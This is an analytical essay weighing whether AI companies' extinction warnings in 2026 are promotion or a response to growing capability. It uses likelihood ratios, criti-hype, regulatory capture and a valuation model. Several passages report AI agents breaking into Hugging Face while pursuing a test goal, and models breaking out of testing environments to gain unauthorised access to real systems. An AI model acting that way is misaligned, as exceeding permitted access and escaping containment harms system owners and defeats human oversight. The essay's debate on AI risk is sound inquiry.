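# Are AI extinction warnings hype that serves company valuations, or a response to growing capability?

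## The dispute and how evidence could settle it

In September 2026, a long-running argument about artificial intelligence reached a mass audience. Some people who build AI systems warn that the technology could kill everyone. Critics reply that these warnings are promotion that makes the product look powerful, draws in investors and helps the largest companies shape regulation. Others say the worry is much older than the products and has become visible because AI systems have become more capable.

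Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, prompted the dispute when he resigned on Tuesday 8 September from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text. In posts on the social network X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100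 million people overnight.

Then Evan Hubinger, a senior employee who had not resigned, agreed with him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's team for alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. In his reply, printed in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that senior staff generally worry more than junior staff.

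The number has been repeated more widely than its qualifications. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that Hubinger gave a personal view, not a company estimate, and LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reproduces a post that Marks also labelled as personal. Hubinger and Coxon both said that today's models pose little or no threat of extinction. Coxon told CNN that the worst current systems could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. He fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

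Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that commentators immediately took Hubinger's post for either a disastrous communications slip or calculated fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. A columnist for the Swedish business site Dagens PS took it for marketing. In *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument* ("Doomsday is the AI industry's best sales argument"), he asked who profits and found it suspicious that an account with hardly any earlier posts could draw 140 million views. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* leaned towards a slip, because the warning might complicate the share sale.

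Both readings rest on the fact that the warnings came from a company about to sell shares. Such a company has much to gain from looking powerful but also much to lose from frightening legislators, so the timing alone does not show whether the warnings were planned to help the sale or were a blunder.

### Extinction risk and p(doom)

Extinction risk, in the strict sense, is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Hubinger's figure refers to this risk. Marks's wording is broader, and surveys of researchers often broaden the question in a similar way by including the permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, where people survive but lose control of events.

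The slang term p(doom) is even looser. It means a person's own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and each speaker decides what counts as catastrophe and by when. Axios collected several such numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, has given a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Elon Musk has given a figure as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's number is the largest of these and the least clearly about extinction, since many outcomes could be that bad and still leave most people alive. Hubinger's estimate has a ten-year limit, while Axios quotes the others with no time span. Because of these differences, the numbers should not be averaged.

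These numbers are also subjective estimates, not measurements. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork. Anthony Ha, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, similarly said that "more than 10%" is a subjective probability with no calculation behind it that anyone could check, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), which reported the TechCrunch editors' discussion in Chinese. That criticism is correct, but it doesn't show that the figures are insincere, because a subjective probability describes how confident a person is, and a person can be sincerely 10% confident of something without having computed it. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

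The Swedish columnist goes further and treats the precision of the figure as a sales technique, writing that it is ten per cent, not nine or eleven. But Hubinger wrote "more than 10%", which gives a minimum rather than a precise figure.

Loose definitions matter to the argument about hype because a speaker who can choose both the outcome and the deadline can produce a frightening number or a mild one without saying anything false. Warnings from different years or companies are comparable only if they concern the same event.

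### Four claims inside "it's hype"

People who dismiss extinction warnings as hype may be asserting any of four things:

- The speakers do not believe what they say.
- The talk raises the value of AI companies.
- Commercial interest amplifies talk that is sincere.
- The risk is small or unreal.

A critic can hold any of these and reject the rest, and several prominent critics do. Richard Seymour, for example, writes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that he does not doubt the good faith of people like Coxon and Hubinger, although the title suggests otherwise. He argues that a machine supposedly able to destroy everyone also looks worth a massive share of society's resources. He calls this "criti-hype", a term he borrows from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", which does not require anyone to lie.

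Seymour makes a separate argument that the danger is a fantasy. He says a large language model has no goals of its own. In his view, researchers describe its regular behaviour as if it had goals because the description predicts well, then come to treat those goals as real causes that could generate further goals, such as staying switched on. This argument does not depend on who owns shares in AI companies, but it is less decisive than Seymour supposes. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing a goal set by a test. The break-in was far less serious than extinction, but it shows that an AI system can cause harm even if its goals exist only in an observer's description.

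Cal Newport, a computer scientist, rejects both the extinction scenario and the commercial motive. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he accepts that the employees' belief is sincere and guesses that it comes from a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology. He does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He disagrees entirely with Seymour about money. The systems that worry him are agents with hacking tools, few constraints and days of unsupervised running time, which he considers a narrow class. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop building these agents with "essentially zero impact" on projected revenue, so building them is outside the companies' market interest.

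The newsletter Big Technology accepts that many people in Silicon Valley sincerely fear that AI could cause human extinction, but it denies that voicing this fear helps the companies. It argues that warnings prompt hearings and calls for a pause on data centres just when the companies need fast growth to justify their valuations, so as marketing they would be "a massive failure". The newsletter is sceptical of the numbers put on the risk. But if nobody can estimate the risk, critics cannot conclude that it is low.

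So "it's hype" can mean that Hubinger is lying, that he is mistaken, or that he is useful to his employer. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) gives a simpler list, in which the people giving warnings are spectacularly wrong, exaggerating for relevance or funding, or right. It omits the case Seymour describes, in which the speaker is sincere and the employer benefits from the attention.

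Each claim also requires its own kind of evidence. To test whether speakers believe their warnings, one would compare their public statements with their private ones, and with what they do when acting on that belief would require a sacrifice. Share prices, valuations and experiments on audiences can help show whether the warnings benefit companies. To test for amplification, one would look at who gets a platform and whether warnings increase when a company needs money. Determining whether the risk is real requires evidence about AI systems themselves, because evidence about motives cannot settle it.

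### Two claims inside the rival view

The capability explanation needs the same treatment. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that doomsday fears have existed for years and are breaking into the mainstream as the technology becomes more powerful and more embedded in people's lives. This combines a historical claim, that the concern is old, with a causal one, that growing capability produced its recent rise.

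Dated documents can test whether the warnings predate the products, and some critics concede that they do. Seymour traces the basic idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, says that technology people have made such claims for years, and notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. If that is right, nobody invented the extinction story to sell a chatbot. Companies could still have self-interested reasons for today's volume of warnings, because a company can take up an old and sincere idea when it becomes useful. Seymour's own example fits either explanation. Musk, whom he cites as an early source of such talk, was also an early investor in OpenAI, so the fear was already present when the company first raised money.

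The causal claim is harder to test. Capability certainly grew before September 2026. Axios describes leaps within a year in autonomy, in hacking and in the ability of AI to speed up AI research. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Huamani recounts. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares. Better models alarm the people who test them and also bring in the revenue that makes a huge share sale possible, so concern would rise alongside capability under either explanation. A correlation between the two would therefore do little to show which explanation is right. The informative cases are those in which either capability or commercial advantage could explain the concern, but not both, such as growing alarm among people with no stake in any AI company.

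The word "rise" is also ambiguous. It could mean more warnings, stronger warnings or a larger audience for the same warnings, and capability might explain one of these while the news cycle explains another. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argues that the message is not new but that people have become readier to believe it, which is a change in the audience.

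### Belief and benefit in the same person

A warning can be both sincere and profitable, though much of the public argument assumes it must be one or the other. Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, wrote that people there understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first themselves. Someone who sincerely believes this needs capital, the best models and influence over the rules, and so does a cynic who only wants to get rich. Evidence that warnings help Anthropic obtain these things therefore doesn't show whether the warnings are sincere.

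The TechCrunch editors came close to this position. Kirsten Korosec argued that the warnings need not be planned marketing and that many researchers and executives may be truly worried. But she thought a company that keeps disclosing how its models got around their limits is showing off, perhaps unintentionally, because fear of losing control of a system implies that the system is powerful. Her colleague Sean O'Kane was less convinced that companies were showing off. To him, the recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, suggested that companies had not fully mastered their own models, rather than that they were packaging publicity. 凤凰网科技 concludes that the warnings may combine real worry, real difficulty in controlling models and a signal of technical strength to investors.

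Companies and reporters can amplify extinction warnings without anyone making a false statement. A company with a reputation for caution attracts applicants who are already afraid of AI. Managers promote some of them, the press office doesn't object when they speak, and reporters call the ones who speak most vividly. Seymour describes Hubinger's post as officially sanctioned, while Hubinger presented the number in it as his own. A company can profit from a post that it merely tolerated, so the difference matters less than it seems.

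Commercial interest can also lead companies to play down the risk. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, insiders are more worried than their public statements suggest. This is one man's account of private conversations, but it is useful because internal messages could one day confirm or refute it.

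### What each explanation predicts

In one version of the promotional explanation, the speakers do not believe their warnings; in the other, companies amplify people who do. The table lists the two versions separately because they lead to different predictions. "Frontier developers" are the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| | Promotion by speakers who do not believe it | Amplification of sincere speakers | Response to capability |
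|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns | Mostly executives, investors and others with a stake in frontier developers | Insiders and outsiders both worry, but companies give a platform to the worriers who suit them | Insiders and outsiders alike, including people with nothing to gain |
| When | Around funding rounds, launches, share sales and debates on regulation; rarely before there was anything to sell | Concern has a long history; its volume swells when a company needs attention | Before there were products, and more strongly after new capabilities or incidents, whatever the financial calendar |
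| At what cost | Warnings are free, and they stop when they begin to cost money | Companies welcome cheap warnings and discourage expensive ones; individuals may still pay a price | Some people and companies give up money, time or market position |
| In private | Speakers are calmer than in public | Speakers are about as worried as in public | Speakers are as worried as in public, or more so |
| How prices respond | Valuations rise after warnings | Valuations rise after the warnings that companies choose to spread | No fixed direction: up if a warning reveals capability, down if investors expect restrictions |

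The last two columns are more like each other than either is like the first. Evidence that refutes the charge of lying may therefore barely weaken the charge of amplification, which is the only one critics such as Seymour make.

The identity of the speakers is an imperfect test. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) lists researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic who backed Coxon, along with Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A former official's support seems to count for more than an employee's, but Christiano had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, and he joined its board in the same week. Experts in this field tend to have worked in the industry, so a test that admitted only people with no connection to it would exclude many who have seen the systems at close range. Marks's remark about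 seniority has a similar defect, because senior staff know more but also usually own more shares.

Timing is even weaker evidence. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in one fortnight in June 2026 both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. When warnings, launches and fundraising come this close together, a critic can connect the warnings with the fundraising and a defender can connect them with the new models.

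Share prices can be used to test whether extinction warnings raise a company's value, but they are much weaker evidence of why people give those warnings. The usual measure is the abnormal return, which is a share's price change minus the change expected from the market's movement that day. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, calls the prospect of apocalypse "surprisingly bullish", and Korosec suggested that the market might value a company more highly the more dangerous its models appear. A positive abnormal return would support the claim that such talk raises company value, but it would not show that anyone spoke for that purpose. Share prices are also poor evidence about the risk of extinction itself. In discussing Anthropic's first day of trading, 19 November, The Business Times explains that shareholders profit if the fears are overblown, and that nobody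 will be left to regret buying the shares if the fears are right.

### How much a warning is worth as evidence

One way to keep such arguments honest is to ask how probable a piece of evidence would be under each explanation. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If sincere speakers and insincere speakers would be equally likely to do something, the ratio is 1 and the observation tells us nothing, however dramatic it is. Bayes' rule then says how far to move:

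odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

An imaginary executive about whom nothing is known might be given a 50% probability of being sincere, or odds of 1 to 1. All the numbers here are illustrative; nobody has measured them. If a sincere executive would issue a public warning with probability 0.8, and an insincere one, who sees an advantage in it, with probability 0.6, then a warning multiplies the odds of sincerity by 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. The odds become 1.33 to 1, and the probability of sincerity rises from 50% to 57%.

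Now suppose the executive instead gives up a large sum of money for the sake of the stated belief. Most sincere people would not go that far, so let the probability be 0.3 for a sincere executive and 0.05 for an insincere one. The ratio is 6, which raises the probability of sincerity from the same starting point of 50% to 86%. Both kinds of executive are less likely to give up the money than to issue the warning, but giving it up is stronger evidence of sincerity because an insincere executive is much less likely to do it than a sincere one.

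Economists call the warning cheap talk, a statement that speakers lose nothing by making, whether or not they believe it. A costly signal, by contrast, is an act requiring a sacrifice that a person without the belief would be unwilling to make. Coxon's insistence that his post was not a marketing stunt is also cheap talk, since a marketer would say the same. His departure did involve a sacrifice, because he left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, according to his account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

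The same arithmetic covers some cases that come up constantly in the argument:

| Illustrative observation | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Likelihood ratio | Sincerity, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 57% |
| No public warning | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Costly act | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 86% |
| Costly act that also brings rewards | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.00 | 67% |
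| No costly act | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 42% |

The argument from incentives affects the column for insincere speakers. The more a company gains from warnings, the more likely an insincere executive is to issue one, and the closer the ratio falls to 1. At 1, the warning is not evidence of sincerity or of lying. For it to be evidence of lying, insincere executives would have to warn more often than sincere ones. That could happen, for instance if sincere executives keep quiet for fear of sounding unhinged, but a critic cannot establish it just by showing who profits.

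What people give up by quitting in public needs as much scrutiny as the benefits. Big Technology observes that speaking out against AI companies can make a career, with podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups. If such rewards made an insincere person three times as likely to quit in public, the ratio for quitting would fall from 6 to 2. The relevant loss is what someone who did not hold the belief would expect to lose after counting the rewards.

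Jacobin notes that people naturally ask why the staff go on building AI if they really think there is a 10% chance of it killing everyone. With the illustrative numbers, the absence of a personal sacrifice, such as quitting, lowers the probability that they are sincere only from 50% to 42%, because most sincere people were not expected to make one anyway. If a critic assumes that 80% of true believers would leave, the probability falls to 17%. The dispute is over that 80% figure. Sincere employees have a reason to stay if they believe that worse people would otherwise win the race, and a critic can find that reason self-serving while accepting that the employees believe it.

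Repeated warnings add less evidence than they seem to. Three independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise a probability of 50% to 70%. If all three come from one spokesman with one motive, they are not independent, and the second and third add almost nothing. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's early IPO prospectus repeats the extinction warning to investors. Lawyers list remote dangers in prospectuses to guard against later lawsuits, so such a passage would probably appear whatever the directors believe.

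All of these figures concern whether the people giving the warnings are sincere, and none is a probability that AI will kill anyone. Judging whether their fear is correct requires a second likelihood ratio, which is the probability that well-placed people would come to hold this fear if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would if it were not. The Axios reporters think this ratio is high enough to matter. They argue that insiders see models the public has not seen and that ignoring these insiders would be reckless, although they also call the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Newport would put the ratio near 1, because he thinks the fear comes from an ideology that its holders would have absorbed whether or not the danger was real. Better evidence of Hubinger's sincerity would not change Newport's view, since he already accepts that Hubinger is sincere.

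## The argument that extinction warnings benefit AI companies

Critics have described five ways an extinction warning might be worth money to an AI company, whether or not the speaker is sincere. The warning could make the company's product look powerful, make investors afraid of missing out, and persuade customers and governments to buy AI to protect themselves from AI. It could also lead to rules that hold back smaller competitors, and draw public attention away from the harm that AI already does. These critics agree on little else. Seymour writes for a socialist magazine, while David Sacks served as the Trump administration's top AI adviser.

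Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) listed most of these benefits in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, without deciding whether the danger is real. They added that talk of extinction helps companies recruit by making the work sound important. It also helps the news media, because frightening stories hold readers' attention and people tend to see pessimists as intelligent and optimists as naive. Academics and campaigners who warn in good faith may therefore be giving free publicity to companies they distrust.

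### Danger as a sign of power

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that extinction warnings help sell AI. He reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies, and that nothing is more powerful than a technology that could end the species. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails".

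Lee Vinsel introduced the similar idea of criti-hype in 2021 to describe critics rather than companies. These critics accept a company's claims about what its product can do, but call the product terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* illustrates this with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Doctorow says Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors the idea that Meta has something like a mind-control ray, a technology amazingly good at making people buy things. Anyone who warns that Meta controls minds is repeating that pitch. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the term to fears about AI, and its presenters admitted that their own technology desk was often fond of criti-hype.

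The term "criti-hype" fits only if the claim about the product is inflated. Calling an extinction warning criti-hype therefore assumes that AI could not do what the warning describes, which a critic has to show separately. Seymour at least tries to show it, by arguing that language models have no goals of their own.

Cal Newport finds the companies' behaviour bizarre. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a report that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Ford would gain nothing from such a warning, because catching fire doesn't make a truck better. Extinction warnings work as advertising for an AI company only if buyers think that the same ability makes its system both dangerous and useful.

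The capability that makes a model dangerous sometimes also makes it commercially useful. A model that can find weaknesses in software can help an attacker or a defender. But other dangers are little evidence of how well a system does office work. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) points out that some researchers fear people will use language models and biological design tools to make weapons, which would not require an all-powerful machine.

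Serazio's own research complicates his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The advertisements he describes show AI organising book clubs, writing a child's fan letter and helping with a eulogy. So when companies pay for publicity, they present AI as a help in everyday life. If extinction warnings work as publicity, their likely audience is investors, recruits and officials rather than consumers.

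A more serious objection is that AI companies could advertise their products' power just as well with other alarming claims that don't invite anyone to ban the products. Brian Judge, who directs research on finance and democracy at the University of California, Berkeley, describes one such claim in *Las advertencias interesadas de las empresas de IA* ("The self-interested warnings of the AI companies"). He discusses a paper in which Anthropic's own economists argue that AI will capture a significant part of companies' wage bills by replacing workers. Judge thinks executives will see this as a threat, since firms that adopt AI aggressively would outcompete those that don't. The claim also helps the seller, because a product that replaces workers competes for payroll spending, which is much larger than the software budget that would pay for a product that drafts emails.

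A company that only wanted to look powerful could just warn that AI threatens jobs. So if extinction warnings are deliberate promotion, they must give the company a benefit that warnings about jobs don't. Most plausibly, they change the rules or the terms of competition in its favor.

### Investors and the fear of missing out

Hype usually persuades investors to put money in quickly, before an opportunity closes, and they are disappointed when the product falls short. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, attracts a longer-lasting kind, which he calls "deep hype". AGI's promoters promise that it will transform civilisation but don't say when, so nobody can check the promise now or be disappointed when a deadline passes. Threats of extinction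 help sustain this hype because a technology that will either save humanity or destroy it seems urgent and unavoidable, whether or not anyone can build it.

He shows how much the predicted dates for advanced AI vary. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away, and Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later. OpenAI still raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, at a $300 billion valuation, even though researchers could not agree on what AGI meant.

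Belsunces Gonçalves worked from public statements and documents, which show what company leaders promised but not why investors invested. He says the shifting forecasts often reflect funding cycles, but he doesn't compare the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. His claim that nobody can check the promises is also too broad. Legg named 2028, so people will soon be able to see whether AGI has arrived by then. The probabilities are harder to check, because Legg's 50% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" could be right even if the predicted event doesn't happen.

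The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion seventeen days after Amodei published an essay about five categories of AI risk, including autonomous systems that go rogue. The magazine calls this "not coincidental". Companies rarely negotiate a funding round of that size in seventeen days, so the essay is unlikely to have created the demand, though Amodei might still have timed it to help. But Anthropic raises money so often that almost anything he publishes will appear near a funding round. The same article reports that the company hoped to raise tens of billions more that summer. To show that the timing was deliberate, the magazine would need to find that his warnings cluster around funding rounds more than his other writing does.

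### AI as protection against AI

A company that persuades people of a danger may be able to sell them the remedy. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which presents itself as an identity and financial system for the age of AI. Worldcoin offers to solve a problem created by technology that another of Altman's companies develops.

Governments can also be customers. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that companies tell regulators to be terrified and to accept that only the companies can help. Writing in Jacobin, Seymour sees the same logic in the companies' belief that they must build AI before worse people do. That argument is more persuasive when the feared developers are in a rival country. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that military thinkers compare AGI with nuclear technology and warn of an arms race between the United States and China.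 He thinks this fear helps to justify projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure programme.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett (2026) examined how company leaders make themselves seem indispensable by comparing two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors. Both describe a future that readers could hardly reach without companies like Altman's and Amodei's. Both concede risks and then move past them, in Altman's case after a single sentence. Barkett read only these two essays and did not study how readers responded, so he cannot show whether the essays persuaded anyone.

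His comparison supports the promotional explanation less than it might seem to. In both long pieces, the leaders promoted AI with promises of prosperity, cured diseases and longer lives. Amodei explained in his essay that he had previously said little about the benefits partly because he expected people to mistake optimism for advertising. AI companies that talk about the benefits, he wrote, "can come off like propagandists".

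Selling protection also gives companies much less reason to warn about extinction than about hacking. A bank can buy better software to defend itself against AI hackers, but it can't buy protection from human extinction. Fear of a rival country's AI could, however, lead a government to fund a domestic developer, though officials who really believed AI could cause extinction might shut that developer down instead.

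### Rules that suit the largest companies

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both benefited from laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. The Baptists gave legislators a moral reason for the law, and the bootleggers gained a day without legal competitors. Both groups could benefit without conspiring, even if the Baptists were sincere.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applied the idea to AI in an essay that June. He described fear of AI as a moral panic. He called people who spread it out of conviction Baptists and those who exploit it bootleggers (SiliconANGLE, 2023). His bootleggers include chief executives who would profit from rules that protect them from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. This is a theory of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it should restrain.

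Strict rules can help large companies when complying costs every developer the same amount. Suppose each developer must spend $20 million a year on safety tests and lawyers. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 40% for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. The large company dislikes the expense but may welcome the heavier burden on the start-up.

According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and argued that it wants government regulation with the hidden goal of sidelining competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Judge suggests that American laboratories may hope talk of existential risk will revive shelved restrictions on Chinese models and so protect the laboratories from cheaper competition. DeepSeek, Tencent, Z.ai and Qwen now handle about 42% of requests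 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models.

Whether rules about extreme risk favour large companies depends on how legislators write them. A law that covers only the largest models imposes costs on the companies that can afford to train them and exempts small developers. Swoboda and colleagues describe how, in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk, complaining that it concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. A rule like that does little to keep out start-ups. Requiring a licence for every developer, or banning open models, would suit Andreessen's bootleggers much better.

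Bristow and colleagues report another version of the argument, in which companies call for rules on hypothetical future systems to avoid regulation of the products they sell today. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they want heavy regulation to crush competitors. A company could want both, with strict rules for its rivals and loose rules for itself, but critics who say that "the companies want regulation" should specify which rules they mean. Lobbying records can then show whether the companies worked for or against those rules.

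A third possibility is that companies ask for regulation because they expect not to get it. Judge compares AI companies with ExxonMobil, which endorsed carbon taxes in principle while betting that politicians would never impose serious ones. He cites a 2015 email in which Altman assured Musk that their new lab would strongly support all regulation. He also says Anthropic denied the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. He argues that if a company claims its technology is dangerous enough to justify slowing development or excluding competitors, it should at least submit to independent scrutiny. Otherwise the company decides both how dangerous the technology is and what to do about it.

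Calls for a slowdown raise the same suspicion. In an Anthropic paper of June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. The Star explains that the pause would apply only if no competitor took advantage of it, a condition widely thought almost impossible to meet soon. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, said the companies' talk of slowing down struck him as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm public hostility to AI.

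A company gives up little by making a proposal with this condition. But a company that truly feared losing the race to someone more reckless would ask for the same condition, so an honest company is about as likely to make the proposal as a cynical one. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the proposal is weak evidence about sincerity.

### Attention to present harms

The last argument is that talk of extinction distracts from other harms. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argues that the real danger is in present job losses, surveillance and concentration of power, according to The Star. Swoboda and colleagues report that Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for her work on bias, sees the extinction story as a diversion tactic by people who have invested heavily in AI companies, and doubts the credibility of those who switch from praising AI to warning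 about it.

The linguist Emily Bender has a different explanation of why wealthy people dwell on extinction. In a passage that Bristow and colleagues quote, she writes that they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". Biased software may deny other people loans or send police to their homes, but extinction would kill billionaires too. Under her explanation, wealthy people's fear could be sincere and still reflect their position in life. Belsunces Gonçalves borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems.

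Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into formal steps to test each one. The first premise is that talk of existential risk, by which they mainly mean extinction, has four effects. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

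| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | They found no evidence. ChatGPT more simply explains both the money and the worry | Not necessarily, since money can support work on present and future harms |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. Executives are prominent, but academics, politicians and campaigners also signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk | Probably not. Executives were already powerful, and those in tobacco and energy played risks down | Self-regulation could, but companies in many industries want it |
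| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Little evidence. Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" | Doubtful. Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts stopped staff from reporting safety risks to regulators | To some extent, if companies also played down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Little evidence. California passed laws on deepfakes, and President Biden's order on AI covered bias and fraud | The California veto suggests otherwise | Possible in principle |

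They also reject the second premise as a general rule, because attention is not always a fixed quantity. Interest in AI ethics, as measured by internet searches, grew or held steady while interest in existential risk rose. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, a developer worried about bias might prioritize cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective.

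The rebuttal is strongest on causation. A popular chatbot could have produced both the rising investment and the frightening talk, but critics often assume that the talk brought in the money. The OpenAI contracts also count against the promotional explanation, because a company that profited from frightening people would have little reason to silence frightened employees.

Other parts are weaker. Attention to present harms can grow while its share of all attention falls, and a critic such as Gebru could reasonably care about the share. The political examples come mostly from 2024 or earlier, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Researchers have since tested whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms by showing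 the warnings to some people and not to others, which is the best way to settle the question.

Even if the warnings did distract people, using them for that purpose would be risky for a company. Swoboda and colleagues observe that frightened politicians and voters may demand more regulation of today's products.

### A model of the gain and the cost

Simple arithmetic can show when that gamble would pay. Suppose an AI laboratory is worth 1,000, in whatever currency. A warning makes its systems look more capable and adds 5% to its value, or 50. The same warning makes governments more likely to impose a binding slowdown, which would destroy 40% of the value, or 400. All these numbers are invented for illustration. The expected effect is:

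change in value = 50 − (400 × increase in the chance of a slowdown)

If the warning raises the chance of a slowdown by ten percentage points, the expected cost is 40 and the company comes out 10 ahead. If it raises the chance by fifteen points, the cost is 60 and the company loses 10. The break-even point is 50 divided by 400, or 12.5 percentage points. It moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

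| Gain from looking capable | Loss if a slowdown comes | Break-even increase in the chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 25 points |
| 5% | 40% | 12.5 points |
| 5% | 80% | 6.25 points |
| 1% | 40% | 2.5 points |

AI companies repeat their extinction warnings. Investors may learn something about what AI can do from the first warning, but they gain little from the hundredth, which might still influence a legislator. If promotion were the only purpose of the warnings, one would expect a company to lose interest in issuing them once its investors were convinced.

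The model can also be used to quantify the objection that other warnings would work equally well as marketing. Suppose a warning about jobs adds the same 50 but raises the chance of a slowdown by only two percentage points. It is then worth 42 to the company, compared with 10 for an extinction warning that raises the chance by ten points, so a manager interested only in valuation would warn about jobs instead.

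A company that supplies chips to AI laboratories is in a worse position because it sells to competing laboratories and gains little if one of them looks more advanced than the rest. A binding slowdown would cut orders from all of them. If the supplier is also worth 1,000 and would also lose 40%, a ten-point increase in the chance of a slowdown lowers its expected value by 40, with no offsetting gain. The supplier would benefit only if the warning persuaded investors to spend more on AI as a whole. Otherwise, the model predicts that chip makers will dismiss extinction fears even when their customers encourage those fears.

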